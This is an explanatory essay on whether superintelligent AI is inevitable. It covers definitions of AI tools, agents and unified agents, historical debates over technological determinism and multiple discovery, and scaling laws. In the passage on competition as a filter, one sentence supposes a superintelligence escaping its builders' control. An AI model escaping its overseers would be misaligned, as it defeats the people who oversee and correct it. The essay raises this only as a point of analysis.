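# Is Superintelligent AI Inevitable or a Choice?

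## What is in dispute, and what "inevitable" can mean

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. Several of the world's largest technology companies are trying to build it. Some people think it will arrive whatever anyone decides, because the logic of invention, the trend in computing or the rivalry between companies and states will lead to it. Others think particular communities and funders chose this goal, and that people could develop AI in another form or stop well short of superintelligence.

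Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the case for inevitability at a dinner in 2019: "Technology happens because it is possible." He was paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer, who led the project to build the atomic bomb. Cade Metz of the New York Times, who was dining with him, reported the remark in a 2023 profile that the NZ Herald (2023) republished. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, disagrees. In his essay *Keep the Future Human*, last revised in 2025, Aguirre (2023) urges governments to block AI that is at once autonomous, general and smarter than people. He calls the belief that such systems must come "a choice masquerading as fate" in the chapter *The choice before us*.

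Altman was talking about technology in general, while Aguirre was talking about one kind of machine. "Superintelligence is inevitable" combines at least four claims: that very capable AI will exist, that it will be general, that it will take the form of one autonomous agent, and that it will come soon. Someone can be sure that capable, general AI is coming and still doubt that it will be a single agent or that it will arrive this decade. People on both sides tend to establish one of these claims and then assume another.

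### Tools, agents and superintelligence

Take a business trip. A saleswoman in Lyon has to spend two days with a customer in Hamburg.

An AI tool produces information or other output that a person uses to decide and act. For someone planning a trip, it lists flights, compares hotels and drafts an itinerary, but the traveler chooses and pays. Aguirre said in an interview with TWiT, a podcast network, that such systems "sit there until you ask them to do something".

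An AI agent carries out a multi-step task by taking actions itself. For example, a traveler gives it dates and a budget, and it books and pays for the flight and the room, then rebooks if a strike grounds the plane. It may have to ask her before it spends money. It may have no knowledge outside travel, and its job ends when she gets home.

A unified agent is a single system that has its own goals across many domains and acts on them over long periods without step-by-step approval. Its goal might be to raise the firm's sales in Germany. Without waiting for a travel request, it might decide that someone should visit Hamburg, then pick the saleswoman, write the contract she takes with her and change the price list the week after.

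How much a system can do is separate from who decides what it does. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work. An AGI could handle the booking, the contract law and the customer's engineering questions as well as the staff do, and still do each only on request. A superintelligence would do them all better than the best specialists, but the definition leaves open whether it waits for instructions. Many systems could also cover the same range of work together, with one for fares, one for visas and one for contracts, and none in charge of the whole plan. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, calls this arrangement AI services.

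The meaning of "AGI is inevitable" depends on how AGI is defined. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) find no agreed definition and argue that every candidate carries a judgement about which abilities are worth having. They quote OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Aguirre, in *Executive summary*, also requires high autonomy, combined with generality and intelligence at or above the level of the most capable humans. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) require only roughly median human ability on most cognitive tasks. So someone who says "AGI is inevitable" using OpenAI's definition is also claiming that the systems will be highly autonomous, whereas under DeepMind's definition the claim is only about ability, at a considerably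 lower level than Aguirre requires.

Superintelligence has a similar range of definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book popularized the word, means an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually every domain of interest (quoted in Wikipedia's *Nick Bostrom*). Genewein and colleagues use a more demanding definition, requiring a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. They add that one superintelligence might consist of millions of instances running in parallel. The number of copies therefore doesn't determine whether a system is a unified agent. A million copies pursuing one set of goals would be a unified agent, while a market of specialist programs, each doing a bounded job for a different customer, would not. Genewein and colleagues treat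 both arrangements as real possibilities.

### Four senses of "inevitable"

"Inevitable" can mean that superintelligent AI will arrive eventually, as long as science continues. It can also mean that superintelligence will arrive soon, in a particular form, or whatever anyone does, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

Bostrom (2009) gives the most careful statement of the "eventually" claim in *The Future of Humanity* and calls it the technological completion conjecture. It holds that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain every important basic capability "that could be obtained through some possible technology", where "possible" means consistent with physical law and material constraints. Bostrom argues that funding and fashion affect the order in which capabilities arrive, but have much less effect on whether they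 arrive. As instruments improve and understanding spreads, a neglected line of research gets easier until a tiny effort is enough, or researchers reach the capability by an indirect route.

This is an if-then statement, and the "if" concerns what people do. Bostrom says one could accept the conjecture and still expect research to stop before the list is complete. The conjecture leads to superintelligence only if research continues and superintelligence is physically feasible. As *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) points out, Bostrom thinks both are likely but guarantees neither.

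The condition is also broader than it looks, because it fails only if research in general stops. If the world permanently refused to build superintelligence but carried on with the rest of science, the condition would hold and the conclusion would not, so the conjecture would be false. Bostrom allows for this when he says that the conjecture fails if people could develop some technology that an important capability requires but never do. (It also fails if some capability is possible but too hard to reach even with endless effort.) So nobody can use the conjecture to prove that a refusal must break down, because the conjecture assumes that it will. Bostrom's point about falling difficulty is a real problem for any lasting ban. Building superintelligence gets easier each decade, which makes refusal harder to maintain but not impossible.

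The conjecture has two more limits, both stated in his text. It is about capabilities, and a capability such as designing a vaccine in a day might come from a set of tools or from a unified agent. He also writes that obtaining a capability does not imply that anyone will use it.

The conjecture doesn't help us judge whether superintelligence will arrive soon, because we can be confident that something will eventually happen without knowing when. Bostrom compares the long-run future to a traveller who may be hard to locate an hour into her journey but can be predicted to have arrived after five. An early arrival also depends on things that an eventual one doesn't require, most obviously money. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute (raw computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grows about tenfold a year. They multiply annual factors of 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5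 for larger investment and 3 for better algorithms. The investment factor depends on boards and investors deciding each year to increase spending again. If spending stayed flat, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year. A forecast based on such a trend is a claim of conditional inevitability, meaning that something will happen if stated conditions persist, so it is only reliable if those conditions are likely to hold.

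People who are certain that superintelligence will arrive can be quite casual about the form it will take. According to Fisher and Severini, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge published the first statement that a technological "singularity", a transformation driven by machine intelligence, was inevitable, in 1983. Vinge thought nobody could yet predict the technical process that would bring it about, and that this was "not important". For anyone worried about control, that process is most of the question. Altman treats part of the question as open. The title of a Cheeky Pint podcast episode, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026), gives his view. He also told another interviewer that the world does much better with several competing AI efforts, according to Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026). But this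 is a preference about the number of systems, and five rival companies with a unified agent each would satisfy it.

The remaining sense of "inevitable" is "whatever anyone does". Taken strictly, this is technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and that societies adapt to it more than they direct it. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in his newsletter Obsolete, finds the strict version among the "effective accelerationists", a Silicon Valley movement who derive the inevitability of AGI from the second law of thermodynamics and write in their manifesto that the engine of progress "cannot be stopped". The replies he calls common are more modest. People say that AGI is too useful not to build, or that someone less careful will build it if we don't. Both replies are conditional, the first on demand and the second on rivalry. The second is also ambiguous about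 who abstains. Each company may be unable to change anything by abstaining alone, but they might change the outcome if they all abstained together. Lovely answers that technology is "the product of deliberate human choices", which is right but doesn't show that anyone can coordinate those choices.

Fisher and Severini draw much the same distinction among believers. "Strong transformationalists" such as Vinge hold that AI is bound to transform society, while "weak" ones such as Bostrom hold that it is likely to. They argue that believers and sceptics disagree mostly about how to read the history of technology, and only secondarily about the technology itself. That seems right when "inevitable" means "eventually" or "whatever anyone does", but less clearly so when it means "soon", because measurements of actual systems do change people's minds about timing.

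### Contingent in what respect, and where ideology comes in

Those who deny inevitability need to be equally precise, because "contingent" is ambiguous too. An outcome can be contingent in its timing, its form, or whether it happens at all. Bostrom accepts a lot of contingency without giving up his conjecture. He writes that if history were rerun, the Industrial Revolution might happen at another time and place, or there might be a slow trickle of invention instead.

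Evidence of one kind of contingency is weak evidence for the others. If OpenAI's founders had never met, the public might have got its first good chatbot some years later. Metz reports that Google and Meta were building similar technology at the time, but that OpenAI chose to release its version. If so, OpenAI's decision affected the date, and possibly the competitive mood that followed, but it does not show that nobody else would have built such a chatbot. Aguirre's own position is milder on this point than his slogan. He is sure that the timing and form of superintelligence are up to us, and he wants hard limits now, but he leaves open that humanity might go further later, with strong safety guarantees and after a global discussion.

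Superintelligence can be both an ideology and inevitable, though critics who call it an ideology often think they are refuting inevitability. Metz describes how rationalists and effective altruists, members of an online community that had come to fear AI might destroy the world, were instrumental in creating OpenAI. The writings of one of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, helped bring about both OpenAI and DeepMind, by Metz's account. So people believed in the goal before it had customers. Then Microsoft agreed in 2019 to invest US$1 billion in OpenAI, and by January 2023 Altman had raised a further US$10 billion. Investors can back the work for the expected return without sharing the founders' picture of the future. Aguirre says companies now see a chance to capture a large share of the world's US$100 trillion of annual output by automating human labour. At that stage, the work might well continue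 even if every early believer lost faith.

Fisher and Severini argue that believing AGI is coming creates pressure to build it first, which makes it more likely to come. The pursuit of AGI could therefore have begun as ideology and still reach a stage at which no single participant can stop it. Markets now drive this pursuit, but that doesn't make AGI inevitable, since investors can leave and customers may turn out to want tools instead.

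### The situation in late 2026

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, now openly name superintelligence as a goal. OpenAI writes of it as the next thing to prepare for, Meta has a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Genewein and colleagues describe human-level AGI as a concrete next-decade target for many of the largest AI organisations. Estimates of how much AI agents can already do alone vary with who is measuring. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on press accounts of METR's update, reports that the best models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this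 length doubles every 3.6 months. But METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). OpenAI's figures for its own research work are lower. In October, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes the gap between benchmarks and office work as a reason to distrust forecasts of imminent superintelligence. METR's and OpenAI's figures are both rising fast, but they describe AI agents on assigned tasks, not a unified agent.

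The people running these companies no longer talk as Altman did in 2019. On 30 November 2026 he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI may outstrip people (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI's statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, says the company would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control. It also calls it imperative to continue building smarter AI, so OpenAI is stating what it would prefer if the alternative were losing human control, not promising to stop. *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that a week earlier Wang, who leads Meta's superintelligence division, had written that superintelligence is close and that "this path is not inevitable". Both companies say superintelligence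 is coming soon but reject the claim that it will come whatever anyone does.

The rest of the dispute divides into five positions, two of which rely on technical terms. Those who think inventions arrive once their prerequisites exist appeal to multiple discovery, in which several people independently make the same invention at about the same time. Those who trust in scale appeal to scaling laws, which are measured regularities linking a model's error to the computation, data and parameters used to train it.

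| Position | Will anyone build superintelligence? | When? | In what form? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventions arrive once their prerequisites exist | Yes, while research continues; if one inventor drops out, another gets there | Once the prerequisites are in place; individuals shift the date only a little | Mostly open |
| Scaling leads to superintelligence, whoever does it | Yes, while computation, data and money keep growing | Soon, on current trends | Large general models; autonomy is a further assumption |
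| Competition removes the choice | Yes, unless rivals find a way to bind one another | As fast as the leading rival can go | Whichever form wins; autonomous agents, if autonomy gives an edge |
| Superintelligence is the project of particular communities | Only if those communities and their backers keep at it | Their money and conviction set the pace | One general agent is their choice; AI could go elsewhere |
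| General AI need not take the form of one autonomous agent | Very capable general AI, probably; a unified agent, only if people choose to build one | A separate question | AI tools and AI services under human direction |

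## The view that inventions arrive once their prerequisites exist

In October 2025 the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, published a short essay arguing that nobody can stop this from happening. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the barriers only delay it. Their argument has five steps:

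1. Every invention depends on earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope before somebody had learned to grind lenses.
2. Once the prerequisites exist, the invention soon follows, and often several people make it independently.
3. Societies with no contact arrive at the same basic technologies.
4. This happens because physics and economic incentives leave few efficient ways to solve a given problem, often only one, and societies end up with what works.
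5. So humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and in roughly the same way, whatever it chooses.

Their conclusion about AI also depends on the claim that agents that replace workers outright will beat tools that assist them. That claim doesn't follow from the general argument about technology.

The essay ends with a job advertisement: "Want to help accelerate the inevitable? We're hiring software engineers." In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago thinks the advertisement explains the rest of the essay, because AI companies are desperately short of talent and Mechanize needs engineers to believe that refusing to help would change nothing. He compares Mechanize's founders to Karl Marx, who held that revolution was a law of history but still wrote a pamphlet to bring one about. Drago has a rival product to promote, as he co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds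 AI models meant to serve individual users.

A motive doesn't make an argument wrong, and people can consistently want an inevitable thing to come sooner. But the advertisement commits Barnett and colleagues to the view that people can affect when full automation arrives, even if they can't prevent it, because if hiring engineers brings it forward, engineers who stay away delay it.

### What has to come first

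Drago accepts that inventions depend on earlier ones but disputes how much follows from this, since prerequisites rule out some sequences and still allow many others. If two independent lines of research each contain five inventions that must come in a fixed order, the ten inventions can still arrive in 252 different orders. Drago's example is computer security. Nobody could defend a network before networks existed, but tools for attack did not have to come before tools for defence.

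Allan Dafoe wrote his doctoral thesis on technological determinism and later became director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he suggested that people could have invented the seat belt before the car. Advocates of "differential technological development" want to use this freedom over the order of inventions to bring protective ones forward. Dafoe thinks the idea is important but doubts how often anyone can carry it out. Doing so requires finding two feasible next steps, and someone who could reliably find even one could build a great business on it. It also requires foreseeing what each step leads to and choosing one that others aren't already taking.

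Drago's best example of successful steering is renewable energy, which governments subsidised for years before it could compete with coal on price. This required a harm that people could foresee and backers who were willing to wait. The example suggests that the order in which inventions arrive is partly open, though changing it may not be easy.

The economist Robert Heilbroner defended a more rigid sequence in his 1967 essay "Do Machines Make History?". He thought technology advanced along one main path, so the steam mill had to come after the hand mill. His evidence included simultaneous inventions and the rarity of inventions far ahead of their time. But he also thought machines drove history most strongly in one era, when capitalism had unleashed technical change and societies had not yet built institutions able to direct it. On this account, how far technology determines history depends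 partly on institutions that people can build.

### Several inventors at once

If existing technology largely determines what can be invented next, people working independently should often make the same invention at about the same time. Barnett and colleagues give good examples. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently worked out how to make aluminium by passing a current through its oxide dissolved in molten cryolite. Hans von Ohain reportedly ran a jet engine in Germany in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran his in Britain in April. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed notice of a nearly identical design the same day.

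Sociologists had collected such cases long before. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, cites an influential 1917 paper by the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber and a 1922 article by William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, "Are inventions inevitable?", which listed some 150 cases. He also notes that people kept rediscovering the idea of multiple discovery itself. Engineers, lawyers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had all arrived at it over the previous century and a half, and Francis Bacon had described some of its main elements at least 350 years before Merton wrote.

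Merton had gone further in 1961 with the hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog at the University of Turku. One of his cases is Henry Cavendish, many of whose findings stayed unknown after his death until other people made the same discoveries. If other people can make a discovery independently, one person's genius can't be the whole explanation for it.

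Barnett and colleagues quote Merton's 1961 paper to show that simultaneous discovery is common. But Merton was stating a hypothesis, and a list of multiples can't tell anyone how common they are. The psychologist Floyd Allport saw this almost at once. Reviewing the book in which Ogburn printed the list, Allport, in *Social Change*, objected that Ogburn gave no list of inventions without duplicates for comparison. (Other parts of the review rest on racial claims that are long discredited, but this objection is sound.)

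The missing comparison matters because chance alone would produce plenty of multiples. Suppose that each possible discovery has, on average, one person who would make it independently, and that the actual number varies by luck. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counting chance events, 37% of possible discoveries would have no discoverer, 37% would have one, and 26% would have two or more. A scholar could then fill a book with multiples without knowing that more than a third of possible discoveries had never been made. For only 1% to be missed, the average would have to rise to about 4.6 independent discoverers, and about 94% of all possible discoveries would then be multiples.

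There is also a bias in the other direction, because others stop looking once somebody publishes. Several people may have been close to a discovery that is credited to one person. Merton could therefore be right, but the lists don't establish it. The calculation depends on how many capable people are working on the problem. That number is large wherever there is an obvious market and a big trained workforce, so the argument is stronger for AI today than for inventions in general.

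Merton attached a condition that Barnett and colleagues leave out. He wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated *and* enough investigators have turned their attention to the problem, because of social needs or developments within science. He also argued that independent discoverers, however far apart, respond to much the same social and intellectual forces. Hall and Héroult hadn't met, but they had learned the same chemistry and could see the same demand for cheap aluminium. Their case is good evidence that neither man was necessary. But their field was still working on the problem, so the case provides little evidence about what happens when a whole field turns its attention elsewhere.

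The word "soon" needs similar care. Dafoe gave 80,000 Hours a plausible version of it for AI. Researchers had important insights about training neural networks long before computing was cheap enough for those insights to matter. Once computing is very cheap, any doctoral student can experiment, and somebody will probably make the breakthrough if nobody has made it yet. So a breakthrough has a window, which the cost of computing opens and the number of people able to try eventually closes. (Barnett and colleagues use the timing of GPT-4 in much the same way.)

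Drago gives examples of technologies that people had shown were possible but that went unbuilt for centuries afterward. Greeks of the second century BC built a primitive computer for tracking the heavens, and nobody built anything of similar complexity until at least the fourteenth century AD. Roman builders made exceptionally durable concrete, and their successors lost the recipe for nearly two thousand years. Both examples come from times when few people did this kind of work and fewer recorded it in a form that lasted. They suggest that the speed of invention depends on how many people do research and how well they keep records, but they don't refute the claim that inventions now follow quickly once their prerequisites exist.

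### Societies that never met

Hall and Héroult belonged to the same scientific tradition, so a better test would compare societies that developed separately. Barnett and colleagues give the example of the Aztecs and the Spaniards, whose civilizations had been separate for more than 10,000 years when Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519. Both had irrigation, terraced fields, gridded cities around central plazas, currency, dyed cotton cloth and monumental stone buildings. They also each had a monarch, a hereditary nobility, tax officials and a standing army. Both used zero, although Spain had borrowed it from India by way of the Arab world.

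The list has the same defect as Ogburn's, because it contains only the matches. Cortés came in an ocean-going ship, and the Aztecs had none. Drago picks the wheel, which Barnett and colleagues name among the things that different civilizations invented independently. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but had no carts, wagons or potter's wheels. They did have roads. The Maya built limestone causeways, often ten to twelve feet wide, and one of them ran for more than sixty miles.

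Some historians answer that Mesoamericans had no animals fit to pull a cart. Drago replies that people can push carts and wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals. It is hard to say who is right, since a handcart may be little better than a porter on a mountain path. But the historians' explanation does little to help the determinist. If the lack of draught animals explains the missing carts, then local conditions can keep a society from using something it invented independently, such as the wheel, for as long as those conditions last.

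Barnett and colleagues also appeal to biology, noting that vertebrates and cephalopods independently evolved very similar camera-like eyes. Drago answers that people have two eyes and spiders have eight, and that birds can fly and he can't. Natural selection has produced some solutions repeatedly, but it has also produced millions of species that survive in different ways.

A determinist can always say that Drago hasn't waited long enough, since Mexico City is now full of cars. But those cars came from elsewhere, so they show that technologies spread, not that Mesoamericans would have built carts if left alone. Drago calls the longer-term claim unfalsifiable, and he makes the same complaint about how Barnett and colleagues deal with technologies that people have refused. Their claim starts out covering technologies in general, but when they reach awkward cases such as nuclear power and human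 cloning, they narrow it to technologies that offer "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". If we judge whether an advantage was overwhelming by whether people adopted the technology, no case can count against the theory.

This criticism of the historical argument seems right, but the theory's defenders could answer it by specifying the advantage in advance. Barnett and colleagues come close to doing so for AI when they predict that any nation that declines it will quickly fall far behind the rest. They would still have to say how far behind and by when.

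### Competition as the filter

Even if efficient solutions exist, people may prefer others, so a determinist has to explain why the efficient ones prevail. Barnett and colleagues appeal to incentives in general terms. Dafoe proposed a specific mechanism in a 2015 paper and explained it again to 80,000 Hours.

He came to it by sorting out what people mean by "technological determinism", a phrase that scholars had used mostly to dismiss one another. Some mean that people build their politics into objects, as when planners built straight boulevards through Paris partly so that cavalry could reach riots. Others mean that technologies gain momentum, so that once a country has built its cities around the car, dense pedestrian centres become hard to create. Still others mean that technologies keep having unintended consequences. None of these implies that inventions must come in a certain order,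 and in the Paris case people got what they wanted. The claim that matters for superintelligence is that long-run trends, such as the growth in civilizations' energy use and in travel speed, persist although nobody directs them.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different distinction, between strong and weak determinism. In the strong form, technology follows its own internal logic and determines how society changes. In the weak form, society also influences technology, but technical momentum still has priority. Barnett and colleagues are hard to place in either category. Their conclusion fits the strong form, but half of their explanation is economic incentives, which are facts about what people want and what others will pay for.

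Dafoe explains the trends by competition between societies. A group can ignore a new technology while nobody else gains much by using it. When another group adopts it and grows richer or stronger, the first group has to copy it or lose resources to the other. Over centuries, the remaining societies are those that adopted what worked, even if many of their members would rather not have. The historian Alex Roland, whose argument Jedlička summarises, says that technology only opens a door, and that people choose both when they invent something and when they decide to use it. Dafoe's answer to the door metaphor is that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

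His main case is Japan. In his telling, the Tokugawa rulers gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until Japan had largely lost the technology. This lasted roughly two hundred years. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy arrived in steamships that moved against the wind without sails, showed what his cannon could do to the shore, and said he would return with more ships for an answer. After fifteen years of upheaval, Japan sent people abroad to learn Western industrial techniques, and within decades it was a great power.

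Some of Drago's evidence against determinism is what Dafoe would expect from this mechanism. Drago points out that large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never developed states or complex bureaucracies, and he attributes this to a lack of the kind of competition that produced them elsewhere.

The mechanism predicts that a society can keep refusing a militarily useful technology only while rivals who have it are unable or unwilling to interfere. It doesn't predict when the refusal will end. A determinist in Japan in 1650 could have correctly predicted that the country would one day have to rearm, but the shoguns could safely have ignored him for two centuries. Competition acts only on technologies that somebody already uses, so the mechanism doesn't predict what people will invent, and it exerts no pressure if none of the rivals adopts the technology. It also doesn't favour either of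 two designs that work about equally well.

It also assumes that the technology helps whoever adopts it. Dafoe placed the environment as a further filter above military and economic competition. A society that can beat its neighbours can still fail because it can't sustain itself in its surroundings. If a superintelligence escaped its builders' control, the builders might gain no advantage for others to copy.

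Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, though fear of losing ground to an adversary still moves governments. Much of the pressure now comes from leaders anticipating what a rival might do and acting before anyone forces them to. This makes the theory hard to test. When a government buys a weapon out of fear, a critic can attribute the purchase to an ideology of military greatness, and Dafoe acknowledges that this description could fit equally well. Governments acting on anticipation can also misjudge the threat and rush towards something that would have given their rivals very little.

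### Designs, decisions and the route taken

The sociologists of technology Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, who set out the programme called the social construction of technology in 1984, used the bicycle to examine how a design wins. Athletic young men admired the high-wheeled bicycle for its speed and danger, while women and older riders considered it unsafe. The air-filled tyre was first meant to reduce vibration, and sporting cyclists laughed at it until riders using it began to win races. The low-wheeled bicycle that people ride today emerged from years of argument between groups who wanted different things. But performance also mattered, because the race results won over the sporting cyclists.

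Dafoe started his doctorate at Cornell in a department of this school, where he learned that determinism was a straw man. He told 80,000 Hours that scholars tend to find choice when they study decisions at close range and trends when they study centuries. He compares them to people studying waves. One watches the wind, another throws stones into the water, and a third notices that the sea is highest when the moon is overhead. The third has found a real pattern even before anyone can explain it. If he is right, a long-run trend in the speed of transport is compatible with the history of the bicycle but doesn't explain the bicycle's shape.

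A few decisions matter far more than the choice of a tyre. On 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged this a false alarm and did not report an attack. If he had, the Soviet Union might have launched its own missiles. If history depends on a handful of moments like this, individual choices don't simply average out, and the course of civilization can't already be fixed. But Petrov's decision concerned the use of weapons that both sides already had. It is no reason to think that nobody would have built nuclear weapons in a rerun of the century. Dafoe can accept both points. He joined DeepMind partly because he believes that, at pivotal moments, a great deal depends on the ideas and character of the people in the room.

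Some determinists reject the Mechanize essay too. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a self-described technodeterminist, accepts that the way people produce things shapes how they live. For example, rice needs shared irrigation and coordinated draining of fields, while wheat suits family farms. Societies that farm with hoes value physical strength less than those that farm with ploughs, and are less patriarchal as a result. But the reply also uses the stream metaphor against the essay. Most water runs downhill, but some stays in mountain lakes for a long time, and some ice has been frozen for over a million years. The Amish have likewise kept their way of life despite modern incentives to change.

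The reply also argues that the same outcome can come about in very different ways. On this view, Britain was bound to lose its empire because governing distant countries cost too much. But Canada and Australia left slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Someone who correctly predicted independence in all three cases would have missed most of what mattered to the people living through it.

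### What converges and what doesn't

The historical record supports convergence on broad capabilities better than convergence on designs, dates or uses. Separate societies repeatedly developed irrigation, writing and metalworking, but sometimes thousands of years apart, and they wrote on different materials, such as clay, papyrus, bamboo and bark paper. Only a conditional version of the argument is defensible. If a capability would bring large and rapid advantages, many able people are looking for it, and rivals would suffer without it, somebody will probably develop it and others will follow.

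Most of those conditions hold for AI in 2026, so very capable AI will probably exist if they persist. The argument is weaker on whether that AI will be general, because a collection of specialist systems might provide many of the same capabilities. It is weaker still on whether AI will be a unified agent, which depends on how people design and use it. Barnett and colleagues address that question with a separate claim about what agents can do that tools can't. The argument also doesn't establish when such AI will arrive, which they concede by offering a choice between hastening automation and waiting for others to start it.

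## The view that scaling leads to superintelligence whoever does it

People who trust in scale think they can say more about when superintelligence will arrive, because they believe intelligence depends mainly on computation, and they can measure how fast developers are adding it. They think the field already has the ideas it needs, and that anyone who trains a large enough neural network on enough data will get a superintelligence. If today's leading companies refuse, they expect chips and methods to get cheaper until somebody else can afford to do it.

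That argument combines two claims: that AI becomes more capable if people scale it up, and that people will do so. The measurements support the first claim much better than the second.

### From chess programs to GPT-3

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Rich Sutton describes a pattern that recurred over 70 years of AI research. Researchers built their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helped for a while, but then progress stalled and a cruder method that used far more computation overtook them. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people play. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In a speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Sutton attributes this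 pattern to the falling cost of computation. Over slightly more time than a typical research project takes, far more computation becomes available, so the methods that can use it eventually do better.

Sutton's list has the same weakness as Ogburn's list of inventions. It includes only cases that support his claim, with none in which built-in knowledge kept its lead. People also often draw more from the list than it supports. Sutton praises general methods such as search, but a general method doesn't necessarily produce a machine with general abilities. The machine that beat Kasparov in 1997 relied on search and could only play chess.

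Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer, extended the argument to general intelligence in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), 117 times as many as its predecessor. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next piece of text, yet it could translate, do some arithmetic and pick up new tasks from a few examples. Branwen's "strong scaling hypothesis" is that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they need only train larger and larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on varied data.

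He also explains why predicting text might be enough. An untrained program needs 8 bits to identify each character. Learning how common each letter is reduces that to about 5, and learning spelling reduces it to 3 or 4. At about 2, the program's sentences start to make sense. People need roughly 0.7. Closing the remaining gap requires knowing that ice cream doesn't melt in a freezer, which characters in a story are dead, and what the living ones believe about each other. Branwen admits that this argument long felt like a magic trick to him, because it doesn't show that any feasible amount of text and computation would close the gap. GPT-3 persuaded him because its error had fallen about as far as OpenAI's researchers had forecast.

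### What a scaling law measures

The forecast came from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and recorded each one's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. When the researchers had plenty of data and split each budget well between model size and training time, the results fitted a simple formula:

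L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05, or L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Here L is the loss, C is the computation used in training, and C₀ is a constant. Ten times the computation multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a drop of about 11%. A model with a loss of 3 typically gives the right token a probability of 5%. Ten times the computation brings the loss to 2.67 and the probability to about 7%. Halving the loss takes about a million times the computation. The gains are small but very regular. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, and the depth and width of the network hardly mattered. Kaplan and colleagues added that the curve must flatten out before the loss reaches zero.

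Later researchers revised both the recipe and the formula. The 2020 paper recommended using most of any increase in computation to add parameters. In 2022 a DeepMind team, using a model called Chinchilla, found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the resulting rule of thumb as about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) puts GPT-3's ratio at about 1.7 and estimates that the better recipe cut the computation needed by a factor of 1.75 for models of GPT-2's size and by a factor of 4 for the largest models of 2022.

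Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, trace most of the disagreement to the small size of the 2020 models and to the way Kaplan's team counted parameters. The revised formula also has a floor, E, because some of what people write is unpredictable even in principle:

L − E ∝ C^(−0.178)

Ten times the computation now removes about a third of the loss above the floor, but doesn't lower the floor itself. If the floor, E, is about 1.8, a model with a loss of 2.3 would improve to 2.13, a fall of 7%. The exponent looks much better than the old one, but it applies only to the loss above the floor, which is a smaller quantity. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats any such law as a local empirical model, because the slope differs from one experimental regime to another. Nobody has shown from theory that the line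 must continue to superintelligence.

### From lower loss to new abilities

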